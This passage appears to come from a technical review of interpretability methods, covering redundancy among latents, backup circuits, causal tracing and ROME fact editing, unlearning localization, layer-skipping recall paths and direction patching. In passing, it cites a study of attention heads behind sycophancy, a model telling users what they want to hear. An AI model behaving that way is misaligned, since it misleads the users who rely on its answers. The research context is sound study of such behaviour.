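In an earlier study of 20 pairs of latents related to the same biological process, the median ratio was 0.74. In the new study, the ratio averaged 0.59 for seven triplets of latents related to the same process. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and that redundancy increases as more latents are removed. He also concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these latents at once, because the joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

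The low ratios are compatible with AND gates and are not evidence of working copies. In the gate table, removing one of two copies joined by OR has no effect, but removing both has a large effect, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. For an AND gate, the joint effect is 1/2 of that sum for pairs and 1/3 for triplets.

Low ratios may not be evidence of gates. The formula takes absolute values, so effects in opposite directions lower the ratio even if they simply add. If removing one latent raises a later activation by 0.5 and removing another lowers it by 0.3, then removing both raises it by 0.2, and the ratio is 0.2/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25.

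The measure can also saturate, because a latent's activation cannot fall below zero. If removing A alone switches a later latent off, removing B as well cannot reduce that latent's activation further.

Alternatively, several of the latents may represent one feature. Each triplet contained a latent from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. The residual stream carries information forward, so all three might represent the same variable at different depths. Removing the other two could then have little further effect once the first is gone. A dictionary can also split one feature among several latents, and if a later latent responds only to their combined strength, removing any one of them may switch it off.

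Part of the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also comes from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose each single removal has an effect of 1. A ratio of 0.74 for pairs means a joint effect of 1.48, so the second removal adds 0.48. If the third also adds 0.48, the ratio for triplets is 1.96/3, or 0.65, even though the third latent is no more redundant than the second. The one triplet that mixed two biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, lower than the average for the others. If shared biological content caused the redundancy, we would expect that triplet to have a higher ratio. Triplets of unrelated latents would be a useful control.

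*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same interpretation for a model that classifies particle jets from collisions. Zeroing two of its heads together lowered the score by 0.732, while the drops from zeroing each one alone added up to 2.244. Removing at least one of the heads alone must therefore have lowered the score more than removing both. If the heads were copies of each other, removing one should have done little damage.

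The result can also depend on the size of the set. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied heads involved in three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect of the top six heads was 17 to 24 percent of the sum of their individual effects, which the paper attributes to the heads compensating for each other. For the top ten, it was 96 to 148 percent.

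When units' effects are not additive, researchers can use Shapley values to divide the credit. A unit's Shapley value is the average gain in score from switching it on, across all possible orders of switching on the units. In the OR gate, A adds 1 if switched on first and 0 if switched on second, so its value is 1/2. In the AND gate, A adds 0 if switched on first and 1 if switched on second, so its value is again 1/2. Its value is also 1/2 when the effects are additive. Shapley values therefore split credit evenly between units with equal roles, but they do not show whether those units are redundant.

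They are also slow to compute exactly, because n units have 2ⁿ combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small. The model's full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Sampling random orders is much faster but gives only an estimate.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

If a circuit has a backup, removing the circuit and repeating the search might reveal it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. A model should continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with something inanimate, such as "storm". The researchers compared the average logits of several hundred nouns of each kind.

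They studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In each model, they ranked the edges and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that restored at least 85 percent of the difference between the two prompts. That set contained 1.74 percent of the edges in Qwen and 7 to 13 percent in the others. They then removed these circuits and searched again, but the best new circuit restored no more than 0.04 percent of the difference in any model.

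Punzo and colleagues caution that a backup might still exist if it takes a different objective or different data to reveal it, or if it is spread over a much larger set of edges. Their other results suggest that the search for a backup was also a narrower test than it looks. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges left 1.4 to 5.6 percent of the difference, and a new search after that removal reached 1.6 to 5.6 percent. The removal had already shown that the rest of the network could do very little. The new search could have succeeded only if the remaining edges contained a good circuit that other edges were canceling, as in the XOR example. It is useful to know that the search found no such circuit.

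The 20 edges matter much more than similar ones. The researchers also removed other sets of 20 edges from the top 200, and every set left at least 58 percent of the difference. But one of the highest-scoring edges runs from the input to the first MLP, and the two prompts differ only in the verb. Cutting off information about the verb this early could disable every later mechanism that uses it, so the model might have two redundant mechanisms in later layers that this test would miss.

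Removing 20 edges destroys the behavior, but that alone does not make it localized. Those edges are not enough to reproduce the behavior, and in three of the four models the smallest sufficient circuit found is fairly large. Punzo and colleagues also describe the circuits as more distributed than those known for other tasks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits by leaving the first circuit in the network and penalizing the second search for reusing its edges. In GPT-2, they found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two combined. The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms for a task coexist in normal operation, rather than one mechanism with a backup that activates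 after damage.

Their own removal test makes this claim hard to accept as it stands. When they removed either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names. If the other circuit were a working alternative, the model should have kept choosing correctly. Accuracy may have fallen because both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, which is about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would share. Alternatively, the edges outside both circuits may interfere with the second circuit unless the experimenter zeroes them too.

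The search also rewarded circuits whose removal disrupts the task, which may have favored such pairs. Testing each circuit without the shared edges would help distinguish between the explanations. The experiment shows that two largely different sets of edges can each do the task in isolation, but not that the model uses both on an ordinary run.

### Different circuits for different inputs

Two searches may also return different circuits because they used different inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this means that the model processes those inputs differently. Their main task was copying, in which the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They filled the sequences with words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common in the training data, or with a mixture. They obtained 75 circuits by using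 three random samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

On average, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 37 to 76 percent of their combined edges, depending on the model. But circuits from different samples of the same band shared only 39 to 80 percent. Word frequency made a small, reliable difference, and most of the variation came from repeating the search on new samples.

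To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in every condition and added edges found for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, whereas edges specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers found similarly broad transfer on a subject–verb agreement task.

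Makou and colleagues attribute this to how ACDC deletes edges. If either of two edges can perform the same function, ACDC can delete one but must then keep the other, so a small difference in the inputs may determine which one remains. Removing the resulting circuit reduced accuracy to zero in nearly every case, so a circuit that passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity may still be only one of many that would pass.

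A circuit's apparent quality also depended on whether the unit was a component or a connection. Using the connections found in every condition, the researchers got accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when they kept all outgoing connections from the selected components instead of only the selected connections. Circuits can therefore look more complete and more alike when researchers compare whole components.

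As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that does need two mechanisms. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorized table after another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules shared 21 percent of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can thus detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

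The evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words is stronger than the evidence for a single copying mechanism. If a model had two redundant routes that both worked for every word, edges from either could help in every frequency band. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with several independent pathways, and that testing for them would require removing multiple circuits.

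## Patching across layers, tested on factual recall

Researchers have often looked for where a language model connects "Space Needle" with "Seattle" by patching one layer after another and checking whether each patch restores the answer. Causal tracing, the best-known version of this experiment, suggested that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts. It became the basis for methods that edit facts in those layers.

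### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually makes the model lose the answer.
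3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let later layers respond.

This is a form of denoising. Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(h) its probability after restoring activation h. Then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*.

On average, the noise lowered the right answer's probability from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. The new finding was that restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also raised the probability, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there.

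Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP in the middle layers recalls some properties of the subject and adds them to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. So their hypothesis localizes recall to one token and one type of component, but to a range of layers rather than a single layer.

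### What a plateau of layers can show

Restoring the residual stream often works about equally well over a broad range of layers. This can happen even if only some of those layers contribute to the computation. A layer's output stays in the stream, so restoring the stream at a later layer also restores what earlier layers computed. Restoring it before the computation works too, because the layers that follow can then do the computation on clean input.

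Suppose two networks have each gathered the subject's full name at the name's last token by layer 5, and later tokens read the fact from that position after layer 15. In one network, the MLP in layer 10 supplies the whole fact, while in the other, the MLPs in layers 6 to 15 each supply a tenth of it. The table shows how much of the answer each intervention recovers.

| Intervention at the subject's last token | Layer 10 supplies everything | Ten layers supply a tenth each |
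|---|---|---|
| Restore the stream after layer 5, 10 or 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore it after layer 5, with later MLPs frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Restore it after layer 8, with later MLPs frozen | 0 | 0.3 |
| Restore it after layer 12, with later MLPs frozen | 1 | 0.7 |
| Restore only the MLP output of layer 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Restoring the stream gives the same plateau in both networks. The plateau's edges show when the name arrives and when later tokens have received the fact, not where the model computed it.

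Freezing the MLPs separates the two networks. Meng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, restoring the stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers. This is better evidence for the middle MLPs' role than the plateau, because it shows that the fact does not appear unless those MLPs can respond to the clean stream.

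The average over 1,000 facts is still weak evidence about how many layers hold one fact. As the restored layer gets higher, the curve should jump suddenly if a single layer holds the fact and rise gradually if several layers share it. But the average would also rise gradually if each fact had its own layer and those layers differed. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the curves of individual facts.

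### Restoring a window of layers

A more direct approach is to restore the output of one MLP at a time, as in the last row of the table. Meng and colleagues tried this for MLPs and for attention layers, and found generally negligible effects. They took this as a sign that the information accumulates across layers, and restored ten neighboring outputs together instead. Their main comparison of the two components uses these ten-layer windows, each covering about a fifth of the network. At the subject's last token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points and attention only 1.6.

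Restoring a window of layers together can make an effect look broader or sharper than it is. If layer 15 alone supplies the fact, every ten-layer window that includes it will restore the correct answer, which produces a plateau ten layers wide. If the correct answer instead requires clean outputs from all of layers 13 to 17, restoring any one of them does nothing, and a five-layer window works only when centered on layer 15. The plot then has a sharp peak at layer 15, although layer 13 matters just as much.

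Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured this sharpening in GPT-2 XL. When they restored the MLP outputs in a window of layers together, the peak effect was higher than the peak in the summed effects of restoring each alone, by a factor of 1.40 for 3 layers, 1.75 for 5 and 1.59 for 10. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window may keep corrupted information from passing between the restored layers, or that several layers may together do something that none can do alone.

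Part of the gap may arise because the experiment measured probabilities. Suppose the right answer has one rival, starts 4 logits behind it, and gains 1 logit from each of five restored layers. Restoring one layer raises the answer's probability from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, so the five separate gains add up to about 15 percentage points. Restoring all five puts the answer 1 logit ahead and raises its probability to 73 percent, a gain of 71 points. The layers' effects on the logits are additive, but restoring them together raises the probability by almost five times the sum of their separate gains. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20 percent across window sizes, corruption methods and metrics, including the difference between two logits.

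The peak also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda replaced the random noise with a different subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, and the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training. In GPT-2 small, restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the right name's lead after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. This suggests that noise damages parts of the mechanism that a swap leaves intact.

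Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. But the height of a peak in a causal trace measures how localized a fact is only if it holds up under a different corruption, a different metric and a window of one layer.

### The whole stream against its parts

Patching the whole stream and patching one layer's output can give very different results. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared the two in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. The model read a passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and had to give the letter for the passage's language. This task is not factual recall, but it also requires information that the prompt does not state.

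Mazaheri then copied activations at the last twelve tokens from a donor prompt, which had a passage in another language and a different table. The patch succeeded if the model gave the letter that the original prompt's table assigned to the donor's language. This letter did not appear in the donor prompt, so the model could not have copied the donor's answer.

At layer 39, patching the whole stream produced the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs, while patching only that layer's attention output produced it in 1. The attention patch still raised the predicted letter's margin over the other wrong letters, but only about a seventh as much as the stream patch did. None of the MLPs Mazaheri tested around this depth moved the model's internal representation toward the donor's language, according to a readout that translates activations into scores for words.

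The stream at layer 39 contains the outputs of all the layers up to that point, so a stream patch replaces everything they contributed. A component patch replaces only one contribution, and the rest still favor the original language. Patching the output of layer 39 would therefore fail even if a single earlier layer had supplied all of the language, so the failure doesn't show that many layers each supply a little.

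Patching more components at once still had much less effect than replacing the whole stream. When Mazaheri replaced all fourteen attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 together, the model chose the predicted letter only 2.5 percentage points more often than the other wrong letters on average. Replacing the whole stream at layer 42 raised that difference to 42.5 points.

The stream is a sum, so after the stream patch, the patched tokens hold what the donor had accumulated before layer 36 plus the donor's outputs from layers 36 to 42. After the component patch, they hold the same fourteen outputs added to what the original prompt had accumulated. The two patches differ only in what the stream held before layer 36, so those earlier contents must matter. Yet patching the stream at layer 33 had no detectable effect on the answer, probably because later layers read the original passage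 again and replaced the donor's language with the right one. Mazaheri did not test this explanation by hiding the passage.

The earlier contents and the later outputs may therefore both be needed, like the inputs to an AND gate. Mazaheri also cautions that outputs substituted together can be inconsistent with each other, which alone might make the component patch fail. In either case, the failure is not evidence that the variable is spread thinly over many layers.

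The choice of donor prompts also affected the results. On a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, Mazaheri repeated the experiment with four pairings of prompts. Between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects in each pairing, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the components whose significance varied between pairings were individual heads with small effects, so a single pairing can make a behavior look more distributed than it is.

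### Does tracing predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence for their hypothesis. If middle-layer MLPs store facts, changing the weights of one of them should change a fact the model recalls. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory. The subject produces a pattern of neuron activations k, called the key. W turns the key into a vector Wk, called the value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

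To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first searches for a value v that makes the model output "Paris" when the MLP adds it at the subject's last token. It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change from disturbing other memories more than necessary.

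After the edits, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more likely than the old one on 96 percent of paraphrased prompts, and still rated the right answer more likely than the new one for 75 percent of similar subjects. Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took the match with causal tracing as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

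But the procedure doesn't require the old fact to be in W. The search for v uses only the model's outputs, and the formula works the same way if Wk contains no information about Seattle. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit in layer 5 or layer 25 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer, although layer 15 still supplies the old fact. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to what the edited layer writes, not that the edited layer stored the old fact.

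Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between causal tracing and editing success for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. They compared this score with the share of the right answer's probability that causal tracing, using five-layer windows, recovered at the same layer.

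If editing works best where the model stores a fact, the tracing effect and editing success should rise together. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression using only the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures are less decisive than they look because nearly every edit succeeded. The average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every layer except the last. Success varied so little that tracing could hardly have predicted the differences, and the 94.7 percent probably reflects mainly the failure of edits in the last layer.

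The other experiments by Hase and colleagues are more convincing. They used four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway, a task that closely imitates causal tracing.

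This result is compatible with the averages that Meng and colleagues reported. Tracing and editing can both work best in the middle layers on average, even if a fact that traces to layer 20 is no easier to edit at layer 20 than a fact that traces to layer 6. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that accumulates in other layers. Meng and colleagues' conjecture also predicts this result. If any middle MLP could store a fact, then successfully inserting the fact in one of them doesn't show which one originally held it.

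Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a broader version of the same conclusion. They edited internal representations rather than weights, and looked for the best possible edit at each location. In one example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model to show the target behavior, even though the evidence from editing had seemed to strongly support a proposed location. Researchers therefore need to compare a successful edit at a proposed location with equally well-optimized edits at random locations.

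Causal tracing still has a good defense. Hase and colleagues argue that it measures something different from editing. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, while editing tests where a change of weights has the desired effect. Poor agreement between them is a reason not to use tracing to choose which layer to edit, but it does not show that the traces are wrong. Tracing also helped identify the subject's last token as important, and edits work better there on average than at other tokens.

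### Updates confined to chosen weights

More recent work has compared chosen weights with controls more carefully, often to make a model forget something. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge about identities from models that process images and text. Updating only the MLPs with the largest tracing effects worked better than updating lower-ranked or randomly chosen layers. Updates to middle-ranked MLPs removed too little, while updates to the lowest-ranked and random layers also destroyed knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

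This supports using tracing to choose which MLPs to change. But attention also had a strong tracing peak, and updating it barely removed anything. A component can therefore carry information that is hard to erase by changing its weights. By contrast, *Behemoth* (2026), which trains models on synthetic facts, found that updating only attention tended to preserve more of the model's other knowledge than updating MLPs or all layers, at the same rate of successful edits. Neither result alone can show which component stored the facts.

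*SoK* (2025), a review of methods for making language models forget, describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly selected regions of the model worked as well as updating the regions that localization methods picked.

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true location, so a failed comparison might mean that the localization method was wrong or that location doesn't matter. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, and restricted training on each group's details to a random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Then they tried to make the models forget some of the groups.

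They scored each method by the probability that a weight from the true set showed more sign of targeted change than a weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the smaller model, the method that best suppressed email addresses scored only 0.515, so it had changed the model's answers without singling out the weights that held the information. An update confined to the true weights scored 0.915.

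The difference mattered when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten email addresses. They trained the altered models to answer questions about other people's details, then asked for the forgotten ones 200 times. Models updated only in the true weights leaked the fewest email addresses. For numeric details, such as phone numbers, they were no more resistant than models altered with the best ordinary method.

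So a model can stop giving an answer even though the weights that store it are largely intact, and finding those weights can make forgetting more durable. The update confined to those weights used a different training objective from the other methods, so the comparison would be stronger if they all used the same one. Applying the confined update's objective to a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of the benefit came from the location. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether ordinary training stores facts in such confined sets of weights.

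*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compares how well a model retains facts inserted by researchers and facts learned in ordinary training. After editing GPT-2 XL, the study fine-tuned one window of layers at a time on new data. The model lost the largest number of edited facts when the window was centered on the edited layer. It retained its original facts about equally well wherever the window was.

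So only the inserted facts behaved as localized facts should. Each original fact may be spread over many layers. But the average would also be flat if each fact were stored in a single layer that varied from fact to fact. A useful follow-up would be to check whether fine-tuning a given window damages the same original facts every time.

A fact inserted by editing some layers can also depend on the others. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers did not help preserve the edits, although it erased fewer of them than fine-tuning only the edited layers. The fine-tuned layers may override the inserted fact or stop reading it correctly.

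### Finding the layers that one fact needs

The experiments so far restored or changed layers. Hochman and colleagues tested how many layers a model can skip and still recall a fact. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 facts with one-token answers that the model predicted correctly. Their method combines two operations on the activations at the tokens that name the entity, such as "Angela Merkel" in a prompt about her mother tongue.

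The first, called lock, copies the entity's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that they can't develop it further. The end layer is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" when the vector is locked. By then, the entity's tokens need no further processing, although later tokens may still have to read the fact from them.

The second operation, isolate, tests a proposed path of layers. The first layer on the path receives the clean input embedding, and each later layer receives the output of the one before it. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, so anything they pass to later tokens favors "English".

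The researchers searched for a path greedily, taking the best available step each time without reconsidering earlier ones. The search starts from the embedding and makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In their example, the end layer is 9 and the right answer is "German". Feeding the embedding into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding it into layer 4 still gives "German", so the path starts with layer 4. The longest jump from there that preserves the answer is to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches the end layer or until locking the current output gives the right answer.

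They then ran the search again without requiring it to stop at the end layer. This allowed longer jumps and often produced a second path, which they call the alternative path.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that recall is distributed, because most facts need several layers, and non-contiguous, because paths skip layers. In Llama, 33.1 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6 percent in Qwen3. How sparse a path is depends on its length relative to the number of layers it could have used. Layer numbers start at 0, so a path that ends at layer 4 could have used five.

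| | Llama, first path | Qwen3, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen3, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean end layer | 4.61 | 7.97 | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Layers available | 5.61 | 8.97 | 14.93 | 19.06 |
| Layers used | 4.91 | 6.97 | 8.47 | 9.47 |
| Share used | 88% | 78% | 57% | 50% |

The first path in Llama uses 4.91 of the 5.61 available layers on average, and two thirds of the paths skip none, so the typical path is not sparse. For most facts, the result is only that the model needs its first few layers. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen3 better, though its average path still skips only two layers.

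The first paths in Llama also usually end within about the first six of its 32 layers. Researchers could reasonably call this localized if they are interested in coarse location, or distributed if they are comparing individual layers.

### Several layers or several routes

One layer could contain a whole fact even if the model needs several layers to recall it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a layer on the path might extract part of the answer, prepare the entity's vector for a later layer, or convert the answer into a form the model can use. Early layers are especially likely to do general work that the model would need for any question about the entity, such as combining the tokens of its name.

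One could separate general processing from storage by comparing the paths for different facts about the same person. Layers that appear in every path are probably not specific to one fact. Hochman and colleagues compared types of fact instead. Some broad facts, such as which continent a place is in, needed fewer layers than more specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters, but the pattern was inconsistent and differed between the two models.

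The count also depends on how far the right answer leads the next most likely one, because a layer belongs to the path only if skipping it changes the model's top answer. This criterion is as coarse as accuracy is in single-unit ablation. Measuring how much the lead shrinks when each layer is skipped would show how much that layer contributes.

The skipped layers might also affect the result by promoting the wrong answer. Hochman and colleagues checked this by giving those layers the most recent input to a path layer instead of activations about another entity. The first paths barely changed in length, from 5.91 to 5.88 steps in Llama and from 7.97 to 7.92 in Qwen3. Alternative paths also stayed about as long, but they ended deeper, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen3. The choice of input for the skipped layers therefore has little effect on the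 number of layers in a path, but it partly determines where the alternative paths are located.

The entity's final vector is not always enough. In another test, the researchers gave later layers the vector from the end layer but filled all earlier layers with activations about another entity. Llama then failed on 44.5 percent of the facts and Qwen3 on 56.1 percent. In these cases, later tokens apparently also needed information from the entity's earlier layers. In about 15 percent of all paths, correct information had to pass to later tokens as early as layer 0, before the model should have computed the fact. Some of the recall may therefore happen at later tokens, where this method does not count the layers involved.

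The claim of redundancy is based on the alternative paths, which the search found for about four fifths of the facts in each model. Redundancy is separate from the length of the first path, since a fact could need five layers and have only one working path, or need one layer and have copies in two.

An alternative path may share layers with the first, so it might retrieve the fact at the same layer but use different layers to prepare for that retrieval. The search would demonstrate two separate copies of the fact only if it excluded every layer on the first path and still found another path that worked.

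Hochman and colleagues also combined the beginning of a first path with the end of an alternative one. At least one combination worked for 35.4 percent of the prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen3. This is good evidence that some layers can replace others, and that one layer can sometimes replace several. But no such combination worked for about two thirds of the prompts, so the layers are far from freely interchangeable. The greedy search may also have missed other paths, so the percentages may underestimate how many facts have an alternative.

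The most important limitation, which Hochman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model may never use the alternative paths on a normal run. The lock operation already partly tests this. It stops the deeper layers from developing the entity's vector, and by construction the model still gives the right answer, so it does not need that development on a normal run. The deeper layers might still strengthen the answer. Comparing the right answer's lead over other answers with and without the lock would show whether they do.

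## Probes, directions and subspaces

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a variable, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. It leaves the network unchanged, so it can show that the activations contain information about the variable but not that later layers use it. Later layers receive what earlier ones add to the residual stream, so a probe may also succeed at many layers that neither compute nor use the variable.

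Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, gave BERT sentences such as "He smiles" and "Who smiles?". Linear probes perfectly recovered the four most prominent features from each of the model's 12 layers. Because the scores were the same at every layer, they can't locate these features in particular layers. They also don't show that each feature has its own role, because a probe can succeed on a feature that merely correlates with one the model uses.

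### Local and distributed codes in BERT

To get around this, Jalouzot and colleagues did the reverse and predicted activations from linguistic features. Their model predicts the distance between two sentences' activations from the features on which the sentences differ. They fitted it to all 768 coordinates of a layer's output together, and then to each coordinate separately. If a single coordinate encodes a feature, that coordinate's model should fit well, whereas only the joint model should fit well if the feature is spread over many coordinates.

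The results showed signs of both localized and distributed representation. The joint model fitted better than the typical single-coordinate model in every layer. From layer 4 on, the typical single-coordinate model fitted worse than in earlier layers, but a growing number of outliers fitted about as well as the joint model. In layer 5, many coordinates fell into four groups, each dominated by one feature, such as tense or the type of clause. The best fit in each layer used between 10 and 100 coordinates.

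This evidence is correlational and can't distinguish redundant codes from jointly distributed ones. Suppose 100 coordinates each carry the same feature plus their own random noise. Each coordinate predicts the feature poorly by itself, but a model using all 100 predicts it well because the noise averages out. The result would look much the same if each coordinate carried a different part of the information. The coordinates are also in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special computational meaning.

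In an untrained BERT, the features' importance hardly changed from layer to layer, so the rise in the importance of tense around layer 5 comes from training. That doesn't show that later layers use the information about tense found there. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) uses the method to compare models, but it too fits distances between activations, and finding out what a network uses requires changing them.

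### One direction, thousands of neurons

A researcher can patch a single direction instead of a whole layer or neuron. Let v be a vector of length 1, h the activations on the prompt under study, and h′ the activations on another prompt. The patch

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

replaces the component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

A variable spread over thousands of neurons can still be a single direction, like the sum of the four neurons in the earlier example. Whether we call it localized or distributed depends on whether we count directions or neurons.

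Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to patch. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which in its usual form has four steps:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For the indirect object task, this could be whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. For a pair of prompts, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer on the first prompt if the variable had its value from the second.
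3. A matrix rotates the activations, the first k rotated coordinates are copied over from the second prompt, and the inverse matrix rotates the result back.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix until the model's answers match the algorithm's.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the answers match. With k = 1, the intervention is the patch along v.

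Two groups used DAS to look for the name-position variable in GPT-2 small and described similar results differently. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that switched the model to the other name in 75 percent of cases, and they present this as a success in localizing a variable to one dimension. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found a direction in the same place that switched the name in 70 percent of cases. They also tested layer 8's attention heads, where one direction in the combined output switched the name in 48 percent of cases and a direction in any single head switched it in none. They concluded that the information is distributed across heads.

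These findings are compatible because many heads can write to one direction. But the scores of 0 are weaker evidence than they seem, because this measure, like accuracy, misses any head that reduces the right name's lead without reversing it.

### How patching can create a pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change the answer as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is 2 × 0 + x = x. The first unit is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third unit passes x on.

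Next, we patch the first two units jointly along the direction (1, 1, 0), from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) for the input of 5 and (1, 0, 1) for the input of 1. The patch raises the sum of the first two values from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

In general, patching from x′ into x gives

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

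so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch works as well as patching the third unit, which really carries the signal. It takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes half of it to the dormant one. Patching either of the two units alone does nothing.

In each MLP of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. At 100 percent, the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

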